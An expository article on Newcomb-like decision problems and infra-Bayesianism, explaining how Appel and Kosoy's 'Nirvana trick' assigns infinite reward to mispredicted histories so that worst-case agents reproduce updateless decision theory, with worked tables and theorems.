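# Assigning utility to impossible histories to encode counterfactual constraints in agents

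## Newcomb-like problems and histories that cannot happen

In decision theory, a Newcomb-like problem is a choice whose circumstances depend on a prediction of what the chooser will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original example, and Nozick (1969) presented it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A predictor puts a large prize in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind, and the agent then decides whether to leave the smaller prize. Philosophers still disagree about the right answer. Researchers who study idealised artificial agents also work on the problem, because anyone with a program's source code may be able to predict what it will do.

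In a Newcomb-like problem with a perfect predictor, some combinations of prediction and action can never occur. Yet many models list predictions and actions separately and need a utility (a number for how much the agent wants an outcome) for every combination. A designer can give the impossible combinations utilities that lead the agent's decision rule to discard wrong predictions. How well this works depends on the utilities and the rule.

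### Histories, policies and environments

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* presents a thought experiment in which a predictor who never errs and never lies tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

```
fair coin
├── tails: the predictor asks for $100
│     ├── the agent pays ........................ -$100
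│     └── the agent refuses .....................    $0
└── heads: the predictor asks for nothing
      ├── forecast: would pay on tails .......... $10,000
      └── forecast: would refuse on tails .......      $0
```

A *history* is a sequence of alternating actions and observations, such as the coin showing tails, the agent paying, and the agent being $100 poorer. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. The mugging contains only one choice, so there are two policies, paying or refusing on tails. An *environment*, in the ordinary sense, takes the actions and observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation.

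The heads branch does not fit that definition of an environment. The agent does nothing there, so a payer and a refuser have identical records when the coin lands heads, and yet one of them receives $10,000 and the other nothing. A *policy-dependent environment* allows for this by taking the whole policy as an input. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, it is a function ν(π, observations so far) that returns a distribution over the next observation, where π is the policy. For the mugging, ν(pay, heads) is $10,000 with certainty and ν(refuse, heads) is $0. (That post has the predictor ask on heads and reward on tails, which only swaps the labels.)

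Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Nesov's puzzle is that the agent hears the request only after the coin has landed tails, when paying can no longer gain it anything.

### Three more problems

Dollar amounts stand for utility, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The predictor in each case is perfect, which is an idealisation. Nozick required only that the prediction be "almost certainly" correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares usually work with 99% accuracy. The difference matters because only a perfect predictor makes errors impossible rather than rare.

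In *Newcomb's problem*, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in B if it predicted the agent would take only B (one-boxing), and left B empty if it predicted the agent would take both (two-boxing). One-boxers therefore leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

*Transparent Newcomb* has the same boxes and the same sums, but the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills B if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. A policy now specifies one choice for when B is full and one for when it is empty, so there are four policies. The two that one-box on seeing B full earn $1,000,000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full finds B empty, and gets $1,000 if it then takes both and $0 if it takes B alone. The best policy depends on the rule for filling B. If the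 predictor instead leaves B empty exactly when the agent would two-box on seeing it empty, the best policy is to one-box on empty and two-box on full, which earns $1,001,000.

In *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", there is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the house has termites sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The predictor explains all this truthfully in the letter. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent that refuses receives it only when there are termites, and loses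 $10,000 on average. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which the target is a program that trades shares and ignoring the message appears to lead to a $150 million scandal.

### What three decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, holding fixed everything the action does not cause. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the causal agent takes both boxes whatever p is. For the same reason, it takes both transparent boxes, keeps its $100 and ignores the letter.

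Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. When the box is opaque, one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so the evidential agent one-boxes. Once the blackmailer's letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so the agent pays. In transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual mugging, the agent has already seen the box or the coin, and its action gives it no further evidence about either. It therefore takes both boxes in the first problem and refuses to pay in the second.

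Under updateless decision theory, an agent ranks whole policies by how good they look before it observes anything, then carries out the best one. One of the theory's main ideas is that the agent should consider what follows if its decision *algorithm* returns a given output, including the effect on every prediction that depends on that output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, trace this idea to independent work by Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

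| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | take both | take one | take one |
| Transparent Newcomb, B full | take both | take both | take one |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse |

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which connections between an action and the world should count. Two-boxing is defended on the grounds that it leaves the agent $1,000 better off whether B is full or empty. This dominance argument is valid only if the state of the box is independent of the act, and Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to that condition. Causal theorists require only causal independence, while evidential theorists require that the act provide no evidence about the state. Updateless theorists differ from both by continuing to count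 branches that observation has already ruled out.

There is also a dispute over whether the updateless answers are *rational*. One-boxers end up richer, but defenders of causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the action it forecasts, not to how the agent arrived at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Greene holds that the two camps are running different experiments, one on acts and the other on decision theories. Without settling this dispute, a designer can take the updateless answers as the target and check whether a given model yields them.

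### The impossible cells

Newcomb's problem has two possible forecasts and two possible actions.

| | Agent takes B alone | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: B alone** (B is full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (impossible) |
| **Forecast: both** (B is empty) | $0 (impossible) | $1,000 |

A perfect predictor rules out the top-right and bottom-left cells. These cells don't need values if the environment takes the policy as an input. For Newcomb's problem, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* assigns no value to the $1,001,000 outcome, because it never occurs under that ν.

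Impossible histories need a utility when the forecast is treated as a separate variable. Treating it this way is useful because much of the theory of learning and planning deals with ordinary environments, which respond to the agent's actions but have no access to its policy. To fit Newcomb's problem into that theory, a designer can write a separate ordinary environment for each forecast, with the forecast fixed inside it as a *hard-coded policy*. In the environment whose hard-coded policy is one-boxing, box B is full. The agent can still take both boxes there, and the environment has to return some observation when it does.

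The obvious way to value the two impossible outcomes in Newcomb's problem is by their cash payoffs, which are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the predictor foresaw one-boxing and $0 for taking one box when it foresaw two-boxing. A causal agent uses these values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking such an agent, after it leaves a perfect predictor with $1,000, what would have happened if it had taken one box. It replies that it would have left with nothing, which could only happen if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

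Against a 99% predictor the cash entries are unobjectionable. Mistakes do happen there, the agent really does walk off with $1,001,000 now and then, and the figure belongs in the average: one-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With a perfect predictor no event ever tests the entry, so no fact about the world fixes it. The designer must choose a number, and the choice may change what the agent does in the cells that *are* possible. (Agents that reason by formal proof meet a cousin of this difficulty, because from the false assumption that they take some action they can derive any payoff whatever.)

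### Inconsistent and off-policy histories

An *inconsistent history* is one in which the agent's action contradicts a forecast that the model treats as correct. It is easy to confuse with an *off-policy history*, which contains an action that the agent's own policy would not take at that point.

Suppose an agent chooses between a $1 note and a $100 note, with no predictor involved, and its policy is to take the $100. The history in which it takes the $1 is off-policy but still well defined, because the environment determines that the agent would then have $1. The agent needs to know this outcome to compare its options.

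If an agent whose policy is one-boxing is placed in the Newcomb environment whose hard-coded policy is two-boxing, it follows its own policy by taking one box, but the resulting history is inconsistent. Taking both boxes would have been off-policy but consistent with the forecast. A history is inconsistent when the action differs from the forecast inside the environment and off-policy when the action differs from the agent's actual policy, so the two coincide when the forecast is right.

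Artificial values therefore belong only on inconsistent histories. Assigning them to every off-policy history would corrupt the choice between $1 and $100, where the true payoffs are already available. In problems with several steps, *Belief functions and decision theory* leaves a policy undefined after any history that its own earlier actions rule out, so the policy does not determine what the agent would do next.

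### Choosing without probabilities

With Newcomb's problem split into two environments, the agent needs a way to weigh them. Giving the full-box environment a fixed probability p reproduces the causal calculation, in which two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every p. A fixed p fails to capture how the forecast changes with the policy the agent considers.

Another approach is to give the agent no probabilities over the environments at all. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which the agent has no justified probabilities. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, start from an agent that has Knightian uncertainty over a set of environments. Infra-Bayesianism is their theory of learning and decision, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, or a generalisation of one, and the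 agent judges it by its worst case. The corresponding *worst-case rule*, or maximin, tells the agent to choose the policy whose value in the least favourable admissible environment is highest:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over e in E of EU(π, e) ]

Here E is the set of admissible environments and EU(π, e) is the expected utility of policy π in environment e. *Murphy* is the literature's name for the imagined adversary who picks the environment that minimizes this expected utility.

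Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the rule with a fair coin that the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails; when the coin shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. Three of the four policies have these expected values:

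| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |
| Name the side shown | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fourth policy, naming the opposite side, has a worst case of 0, so the agent always says "tails". An agent that gave COPY a probability above one half would name the side shown instead.

The example also shows why the agent should compare whole policies. Suppose the coin has come up heads and the agent ignores the tails branch. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst cases tie at 0. The agent prefers "tails" only if it still counts what it would have earned if the coin had come up tails. In this respect, the rule already behaves updatelessly when applied to policies.

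The rule is useful for problems with predictors because the agent fixes a policy before the minimum is taken, so different policies can meet different environments. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that this lets the choice of policy influence which environment the agent faces, even though each environment on its own responds only to actions. A fixed probability distribution does not allow this. The drawback is that the choice depends strongly on the set E, since a single very bad environment in E can determine it.

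The rule still gives the wrong answer when applied to the cash table for Newcomb's problem. The worst case for one-boxing is the smaller of $1,000,000 and $0, which is $0. The worst case for two-boxing is the smaller of $1,001,000 and $1,000, which is $1,000. The agent takes both boxes because of the $0 in the bottom-left cell, a payoff that no agent could receive. Any entry above $1,000 in that cell would make the agent take one box. In one version of their construction, Diffractor and Vanessa give the agent infinite reward whenever it contradicts the hard-coded policy.

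## Infinite reward for an agent that is mispredicted

Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy, who originated most of the ideas in infra-Bayesianism, published the infinite-reward construction in 2020 as the "Nirvana trick". *Nirvana* is an imaginary observation that ends the history with infinite reward, and the agent receives it whenever its action contradicts the policy hard-coded as the prediction. Infinite reward can never be the worst case, so an agent that judges each policy by its worst case disregards every environment in which it might prove the prediction wrong, and chooses as if the predictor were always right.

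### Building the environments

Four steps turn a policy-dependent environment ν into a set of ordinary environments.

1. List every deterministic policy. Newcomb's problem has two, and transparent Newcomb has four.
2. For each policy σ on the list, make a copy of ν and write σ into the slot where ν would take the agent's policy. The copy, e_σ, produces the observations that a σ-follower would get, whoever is actually acting in it.
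3. Add a rule to every copy: the first time the agent does something that σ would not do, the next observation is Nirvana.
4. Give the agent the whole set of copies, with no probabilities attached, and have it choose the policy with the best worst case.

The second step is like taking a function f(x, y) and fixing x at each of its possible values, which gives a family of functions of y alone. The third step assigns utilities to the impossible histories. One rule covers all inconsistent histories, so the designer does not have to consider how good or bad a wrong forecast would be in a particular problem.

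According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), the Nirvana trick is attractive because people find it much easier to reason about environments that respond only to actions. The trick lets them keep reasoning this way while modeling a predictor that responds to the policy.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem gives two environments. Box B holds $1,000,000 in the one whose hard-coded policy is one-boxing and nothing in the other.

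| | Forecast: one-box | Forecast: two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | ∞ | **$1,000,000** |
| **Agent two-boxes** | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth min($1,000,000, ∞) = $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth min(∞, $1,000) = $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

With the cash payoffs, the agent took both boxes because the worst case for one-boxing was an empty box. Now an agent that takes only box B in the second environment reaches Nirvana instead of finding the box empty, so $0 is no longer the worst case for one-boxing. The other infinity makes no difference here because it replaces $1,001,000, which was already the higher payoff in its row.

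Kosoy suggests modeling a predictor that is right 99% of the time as a perfect predictor plus random noise, so that real errors can keep their real payoffs. The hard-coded policy is then the forecast before the noise, and the agent reaches Nirvana only by contradicting that forecast. If the forecast matches the agent's policy, one-boxing is still worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. The two combinations in which they differ have infinite reward, so the agent still one-boxes. If the noise fills the box for an agent that two-boxes, the agent gets $1,001,000.

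### Counterfactual mugging

The two environments for the counterfactual mugging differ only when the coin lands heads. The agent then receives $10,000 if the hard-coded policy is to pay, and nothing if it is to refuse. When the coin lands tails, both environments contain a request for $100.

| | Forecast: pay | Forecast: refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 | 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × $0 = ∞ | **$4,950** |
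| **Agent refuses** | 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × $10,000 = ∞ | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays. If the impossible cells held cash instead, paying when predicted to refuse would be worth 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50, and the agent would guarantee itself $0 by refusing.

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a wrong forecast can go unnoticed here, because the agent chooses only on tails and so can't contradict the forecast on heads. This doesn't affect the calculation, since half of infinity, or any other positive fraction of it, is still infinity.

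In XOR blackmail, the chance of contradicting the forecast can be much smaller. Suppose the agent plans to pay and the hard-coded policy is to refuse. The letter then arrives only if the house has termites, so the agent has a 1% chance of contradicting the forecast, but its expected utility is still infinite. An agent that plans to refuse when the forecast is that it will pay receives the letter whenever the house is sound, and its expected utility is also infinite. That leaves the two cases where the forecast is correct, in which expected utility is −$10,990 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing, so the agent refuses. In all three problems, the agent's choice agrees with updateless decision theory.

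### Why a correct forecast is the worst case

The same reasoning works for other problems. Suppose the agent follows any policy π. In e_π, the environment that has π hard-coded, the agent always acts as predicted and earns what π earns in the original ν. This is finite if the payoffs have an upper limit. In any other environment e_σ, the agent's expected utility is infinite as long as it has some chance of reaching a point where π and σ prescribe different actions. Murphy, who minimizes expected utility, therefore picks e_π. Each policy's worst-case value is thus its value when it is predicted correctly, and the policy that maximizes this value is the updateless one.

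The argument depends on the agent having a chance to expose the misprediction. If π and σ differ only in a situation that never comes up in e_σ, the agent has no such chance, and Murphy may be able to use e_σ to lower the agent's payoff. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is such a case.

It also depends on the worst-case rule. If an agent instead gave each of the two Newcomb environments a positive probability and averaged over them, one-boxing and two-boxing would both have infinite expected utility, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

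A third requirement is that policies be deterministic. If an agent could decide between one box and two by a private coin toss, it would have an even chance of contradicting whichever deterministic policy the environment contained. Tossing the coin would therefore be worth infinity in both environments and would beat every other policy. Writing probabilities into the forecast does not help by itself, because no single action contradicts a forecast of 50%. Appel and Kosoy avoid the problem by putting randomness into the environment. An agent that wants to randomize consults a random number generator, and a predictor can forecast that action like any other. They also see this as more realistic, since a physical generator may be biased or someone may be able to read it.

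Kosoy has also sketched a version for a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor forecasts probabilities. An imaginary gambler bets against the predictor in every round. If the predictor gave one-boxing a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent one-boxes and loses $1 when it two-boxes. These odds are fair when p is accurate, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If the agent keeps one-boxing and the predictor keeps giving this a low probability, the winnings grow without limit. Winnings above some threshold can then count as the contradiction, instead of any single wrong guess.

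### Whether infinity misdescribes the problem

Newcomb's problem seems to specify a payoff of $0 for an agent that one-boxes when it was predicted to two-box. One objection to the trick is that Appel and Kosoy have formalized a different problem by changing this payoff to infinity.

Kosoy replies that an observer should judge the agent by how much it earns, and it earns as much as an updateless agent would. Kosoy also denies that the outcome of a wrong forecast has a single correct value. From the predictor's point of view, the agent would get $0, and from its own, it would reach Nirvana. To an outsider, the outcome is ill-defined because it is conditional on an event of probability zero.

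In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy added that the infinite reward is consistent with everything the agent observes. A good predictor's forecasts never turn out false, so the agent never expects Nirvana and then fails to get it.

These replies are convincing for a perfect predictor, where no event could settle what the impossible cell should contain. They are weaker if the predictor sometimes errs and the designer has not modeled the errors. The agent would then hold a false belief about a payoff it might receive, and Kosoy accepts that the agent would learn its beliefs were wrong if it got $0.

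### The Maximin UDT theorem

In *Belief functions and decision theory*, Appel and Kosoy define Nirvana as a special observation N that can occur at any time, ends the history and counts as infinite reward. For a set of environments E, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = inf over e in E of EU(π, e)

The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound. It is the same as the minimum when a minimum exists, and it is still available when an infinite set of values has no smallest member. Environments in which π has any chance of producing N contribute infinity, so one can leave them out:

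V(π) = inf over { e in E such that π never produces N in e } of EU(π, e)

Appel and Kosoy require that this smaller set never be empty. If some policy produced N with positive probability in every environment, its value would be infinite, and the agent would prefer it to any other policy even though the reward would never arrive. Hard-coding every policy satisfies the requirement, because π never produces N in e_π.

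Their main result about updateless decision theory is more general than the examples so far, because it allows the agent to be unsure which decision problem it faces. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments. For each policy π, collect the probability distributions over histories that π could produce, one for each member of S. The resulting map from policies to sets of distributions is a simple case of a *belief function*. In general, a belief function maps each policy to the set of weighted distributions over histories that the agent considers possible under it. Write Θ for the belief function that comes from S, and V_Θ(π) for the lowest expected utility among the distributions in Θ(π). The *Maximin UDT theorem* states that, for every utility function,

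argmax over π of [ inf over ν in S of EU(π, ν) ] = argmax over π of V_Θ(π)

The left side contains the policies that an updateless agent would choose if it planned for the worst problem in S, and the right side contains those that an infra-Bayesian agent chooses. If S contains a single problem, the left side is ordinary updateless decision theory, and the two sides agree exactly. The predictor can be inaccurate or absent, since an environment that ignores the policy is also allowed.

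As constructed here, Θ contains no Nirvana. Appel and Kosoy prove a second result that leads back to ordinary environments for problems in which a wrong forecast always has some chance of being detected. In these problems, adding Nirvana to a belief function gives a set of environments that respond only to actions, and removing Nirvana recovers the original belief function. adamShimi considers this translation perhaps one of the theory's most important results philosophically, because it lets people replace a confusing policy-dependent problem with a familiar kind.

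On AXRP, Kosoy said that updateless decision theory had lacked a formal mathematical definition until infra-Bayesianism. The theorem provides a precise decision rule but takes the policy-dependent environments in S as given. Other researchers had tried to start from an objective description of the world, such as a program. Their agent would have to find every part of the program that is a copy of itself or otherwise correlated with its decision, and work out what would follow if all those parts changed together. Kosoy thinks that nobody has found a rigorous way to do this for all the standard problems, and that an agent should instead learn a subjective model that already includes the counterfactuals.

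### Predictors that look infinitely far ahead

The theorem requires that very late changes of policy have little effect now. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a time n such that switching between any two policies that agree up to time n changes the probabilities of what happens now by at most ε. The same n must work for every environment in S. When S is finite, such an n exists if each environment meets the condition separately.

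Some repeated versions of Newcomb's problem satisfy the condition and others do not. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its plan for round 1,000,000, this affects the boxes only from about round 999,900 onwards, so the condition holds. The condition fails, and the theorem does not apply, if the predictor fills the box only when it forecasts that the agent will one-box *forever*. An agent that always one-boxes then finds a full box in the first round, while an agent that one-boxes until round n and then two-boxes finds an empty one, however large n is.

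Appel and Kosoy need the condition partly to prove that a best policy exists, since some problems have none. Suppose a predictor pays an agent $1,000,000 today if and only if the agent will hand over $1,000 on some later day, and the agent cares slightly less about losses the further off they are. Handing over the money on day 200 is better than on day 100, and day 300 is better still. Never handing it over forfeits the million, so for every policy there is a better one.

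The predictor that requires one-boxing forever causes trouble for the Nirvana trick, even though a best policy exists. One of the hard-coded policies is to one-box until round n and then two-box, and in that environment Box B is always empty. An agent that always one-boxes contradicts the forecast in round n and reaches Nirvana, so the environment doesn't hurt the agent for any particular n.

Appel and Kosoy work with *closed* sets, which contain the limit of any convergent sequence of their members. The set therefore includes the limit of these environments as n grows, where box B is empty in every round and one-boxing never contradicts the forecast. The agent that always one-boxes earns nothing there, which becomes its worst case. An agent that always two-boxes is sure of $1,000 a round, so the worst-case rule now recommends two-boxing.

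The exclusion matters little. Any problem with a fixed number of rounds meets the condition, since no policy can change after the last round. A problem whose predictor looks a million rounds ahead also meets it, even if the game never ends.

### Choosing after the coin has landed

The theorem is about a policy the agent chooses before it observes anything. Nesov's puzzle arises later, when the agent has seen tails and the predictor is asking for $100. An agent that updates in the obvious way discards the heads branch from both environments. It then finds that paying has a worst case of −$100 and refusing has a worst case of $0, so it changes its mind and refuses. On AXRP, Kosoy called the counterfactual mugging the perfect example of how naive updating makes an agent depart from its original plan.

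The infra-Bayesian update keeps two extra numbers for each environment. One is a weight, which is the probability, in that environment, of what the agent has now seen. The other is a constant, which is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. After tails, both environments in the mugging have a weight of 0.5. The constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if the hard-coded policy is to pay and $0 if it is to refuse.

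The agent multiplies the utility of what happens from now on by the weight and adds the constant. Paying against a forecast of payment comes to $5,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950, and refusing against a forecast of refusal comes to $0. The other two combinations still lead to Nirvana. These are the same figures as before the toss, and the agent pays. (The full rule also shifts and rescales the results, which does not affect their order.)

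Appel and Kosoy's *dynamic-consistency theorem* establishes this in general. Suppose an agent has followed a policy π up to some history h and is comparing the rest of π with an alternative continuation ρ. Write π[h→ρ] for the policy that matches π everywhere except after h, where it follows ρ. Then:

- if the updated agent ranks ρ above the rest of π, the original agent ranks π[h→ρ] above π;
- if the updated agent is indifferent, so is the original agent;
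- if the updated agent ranks ρ below the rest of π, the original agent ranks π[h→ρ] below π.

The agent can therefore decide what to do as each situation arises, instead of committing to a whole policy at the start. Its earlier self would agree with each decision. Without such a rule, the Maximin UDT theorem would apply only to agents that can commit themselves in advance.

The infra-Bayesian update is more demanding than Bayes' rule, which requires neither the agent's utility function nor its policy in the branches that did not occur. As Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, the infra-Bayesian rule depends on both. adamShimi notes that the theory does not explain how an agent would compute the utility of those branches. The mugging has only one such branch, but an agent with a long history would have a vast number. Appel and Kosoy accept that real agents do not know their whole policy and describe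 this part of the theory as an ideal standard.

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent that has seen tails should care what its earlier self would have wanted. Kosoy responds that the same question applies to ordinary Bayesians, whose present beliefs must agree with a prior that was itself subjective. The practical reason for consistency is that guarantees about learning are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm meant to meet them should stay consistent with it. Kosoy allows for exceptions, such as an agent with good reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

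### Learning which problem it is

So far the agent has started with the right model. It knows that there is a predictor, which of its own choices the predictor forecasts, and what depends on the forecast. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their treatment of the standard problems assumes this knowledge, and they find the question of whether an agent could learn it more interesting.

The trick came out of work on learning. In August 2019, commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argued that decision theorists were wrong to separate how an agent chooses an action from how it acquired its model. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for instance, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box because one-boxing brings more reward.

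XOR blackmail is harder to learn because the environment contains a predictor too complex for the agent to model. Kosoy's remedy at the time was an *incomplete model*, which describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. In one such model, termites appear with probability 1%, whether or not a letter arrives and whether or not the agent pays. Under this model, refusing to pay guarantees that the agent loses no more than $10,000 a round on average. In another model, there are no termites if the agent receives a letter and pays. This model also fits everything the agent sees, but it guarantees very little because it allows for rounds in which no letter arrives and the termites come anyway. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff therefore follows the first model and refuses.

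The method did not yet work for the counterfactual mugging. Kosoy could not express in an incomplete model that the predictor responds to what the agent *would* have done, and doubted that any agent could learn this from observation. An agent able to commit in advance could succeed, because the predictor's response to the commitment would be observable. Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world. Kosoy answered that the commitments would have to expire after a finite time.

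Kosoy later found a way to do without commitments, in what appears to be the first version of the Nirvana trick. It predates the 2020 posts and dates from when Kosoy called such agents "quasi-Bayesian". The example was a repeated counterfactual mugging. At the start of each round, Murphy secretly guesses whether the agent would pay, and this guess replaces the predictor's forecast. If the coin lands so that the agent has to choose, and its choice contradicts the guess, the agent receives an infinite or sufficiently large reward. With a prize worth 1 and a payment of 0.1, an agent that always pays guarantees itself 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 per round, while one that always refuses guarantees itself nothing.

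This version also suggests how an agent could learn to pay without ever seeing Nirvana. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to a range of hypotheses and applies the worst-case rule within each one. The theory is meant to ensure that if one of these hypotheses is true of the environment, the agent will earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees in the long run. Nothing in the repeated mugging contradicts the hypothesis that wrong guesses lead to Nirvana, and that hypothesis guarantees 0.45 per round. Since the real predictor gives nothing to an agent that refuses, the agent can earn this much only by paying.

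Kosoy stated the general result on AXRP. When an agent plays a finite decision problem repeatedly, its payoff converges to the updateless one if its initial hypotheses include the relevant one and the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. As with other learning guarantees, the agent must also be able to recover from mistakes it makes while learning. An agent that meets the mugging only once cannot learn, so whether it pays depends on its initial hypotheses and the probabilities it gave them.

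## The size and sign of the assigned value

A finite reward is enough in Newcomb's problem. Any reward above $1,000 makes the agent take one box, and a reward of $1,000,000 also makes the guaranteed payoff correct, because an agent that one-boxes against a forecast of two-boxing is certain to expose the error. In other problems, the agent has only a small chance of exposing a wrong forecast, so the reward must be larger to compensate.

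### How large the reward must be

*Belief functions and decision theory* contains a version of transparent Newcomb with smaller sums and a fallible predictor. The large box holds $100 if the predictor forecasts that the agent would take it alone on seeing it full, and the small box always holds $1. With some small probability, the predictor reverses its rule for filling the large box. Let that probability be 1%, and let R be the reward the agent receives, instead of any cash, for contradicting the forecast. Appel and Kosoy consider only infinite R, so the figures for finite R are a new calculation from their payoffs.

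One policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. When the forecast is correct, this policy earns 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01. If the hard-coded policy is instead always to take both boxes, the large box is empty 99% of the time, and the agent collects $1. In the remaining 1%, the predictor fills the large box by mistake and the agent takes it alone, which contradicts the hard-coded policy and earns R.

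| | Forecast: one-box if full | Forecast: two-box if full |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box if full, two-box if empty** | $99.01 | 0.01R + $0.99 |
| **Always two-box** | 0.99R + $0.01 | $2.00 |

(Both forecasts have the agent two-boxing if the box is empty. Forecasts of one-boxing on an empty box give Murphy nothing lower once R is above $2, and the agent's two remaining policies always guarantee less than one of those in the table.)

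Always two-boxing guarantees $2.00. The other policy guarantees more only if 0.01R + $0.99 exceeds $2.00, which means R must exceed $101. This threshold does not depend on the error rate, because under a forecast of two-boxing the policies earn different amounts only when the box is full. The other policy then collects R, while always two-boxing collects the $101 in the two boxes.

When R is just above $101, the agent chooses well, but Murphy still prefers to mispredict it. Murphy stops only when a wrong forecast is worth at least as much to the agent as a correct one, which requires 0.01R + $0.99 ≥ $99.01. R must therefore be at least $9,802, almost a hundred times the largest sum in the game. For an error rate of ε, the threshold is $99/ε − $98.

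| Error rate | Reward at which the agent chooses well | Reward at which Murphy forecasts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $101 | $892 |
| 1% | $101 | $9,802 |
| 0.1% | $101 | $98,902 |
| 0.01% | $101 | $989,902 |

No finite reward is large enough for every error rate, whereas an infinite reward works for any rate above zero.

An agent whose reward lies between the two thresholds has the right policy but misjudges how much that policy is worth. If R is $1,000, the agent values the game at $10.99, although it will earn $99.01 on average, so it would sell its place in the game for $50. The error is harmless only if the agent never gets such an offer.

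Appel made a similar point about *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it to the city only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay on arrival. In Appel's version, the prediction is wrong 1% of the time. Surviving is worth 0.5 to an agent that keeps its money and 0.4 to one that pays, and dying is worth 0. An agent that pays gets 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 when the prediction is right and 0.01 times the reward when it is wrong. An agent that keeps its money gets 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from being rescued.

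With a reward of 100, the guaranteed values are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for not paying. With a reward of 1, they are 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but Appel took the narrow margin as a sign that the agent was not reasoning properly, and expected small changes to the problem to make it choose wrongly. For example, if keeping the money were worth 1 instead of 0.5, both options would guarantee 0.01 and the agent would have no reason to pay.

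### The highest reward, forever

Diffractor and Vanessa considered two sizes for the reward from the beginning, infinity and "1 reward forever". Infinity captures more decision problems but introduces "some mathematical ugliness". Rewards in this setting run from 0 to 1 at each step, so under "1 reward forever" an agent that reaches Nirvana receives the best possible reward at every later step. They expected this version to be more elegant and closer to learning theory.

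A maximal reward covers fewer cases because it has a ceiling. Murphy forecasts correctly only if the agent would lose less from a wrong forecast than it would gain from the chance of Nirvana. Appel noted that a maximal reward may fail to meet this condition in two cases: when the agent is very unlikely to reach the situation that exposes the error, and when that situation lies far in the future.

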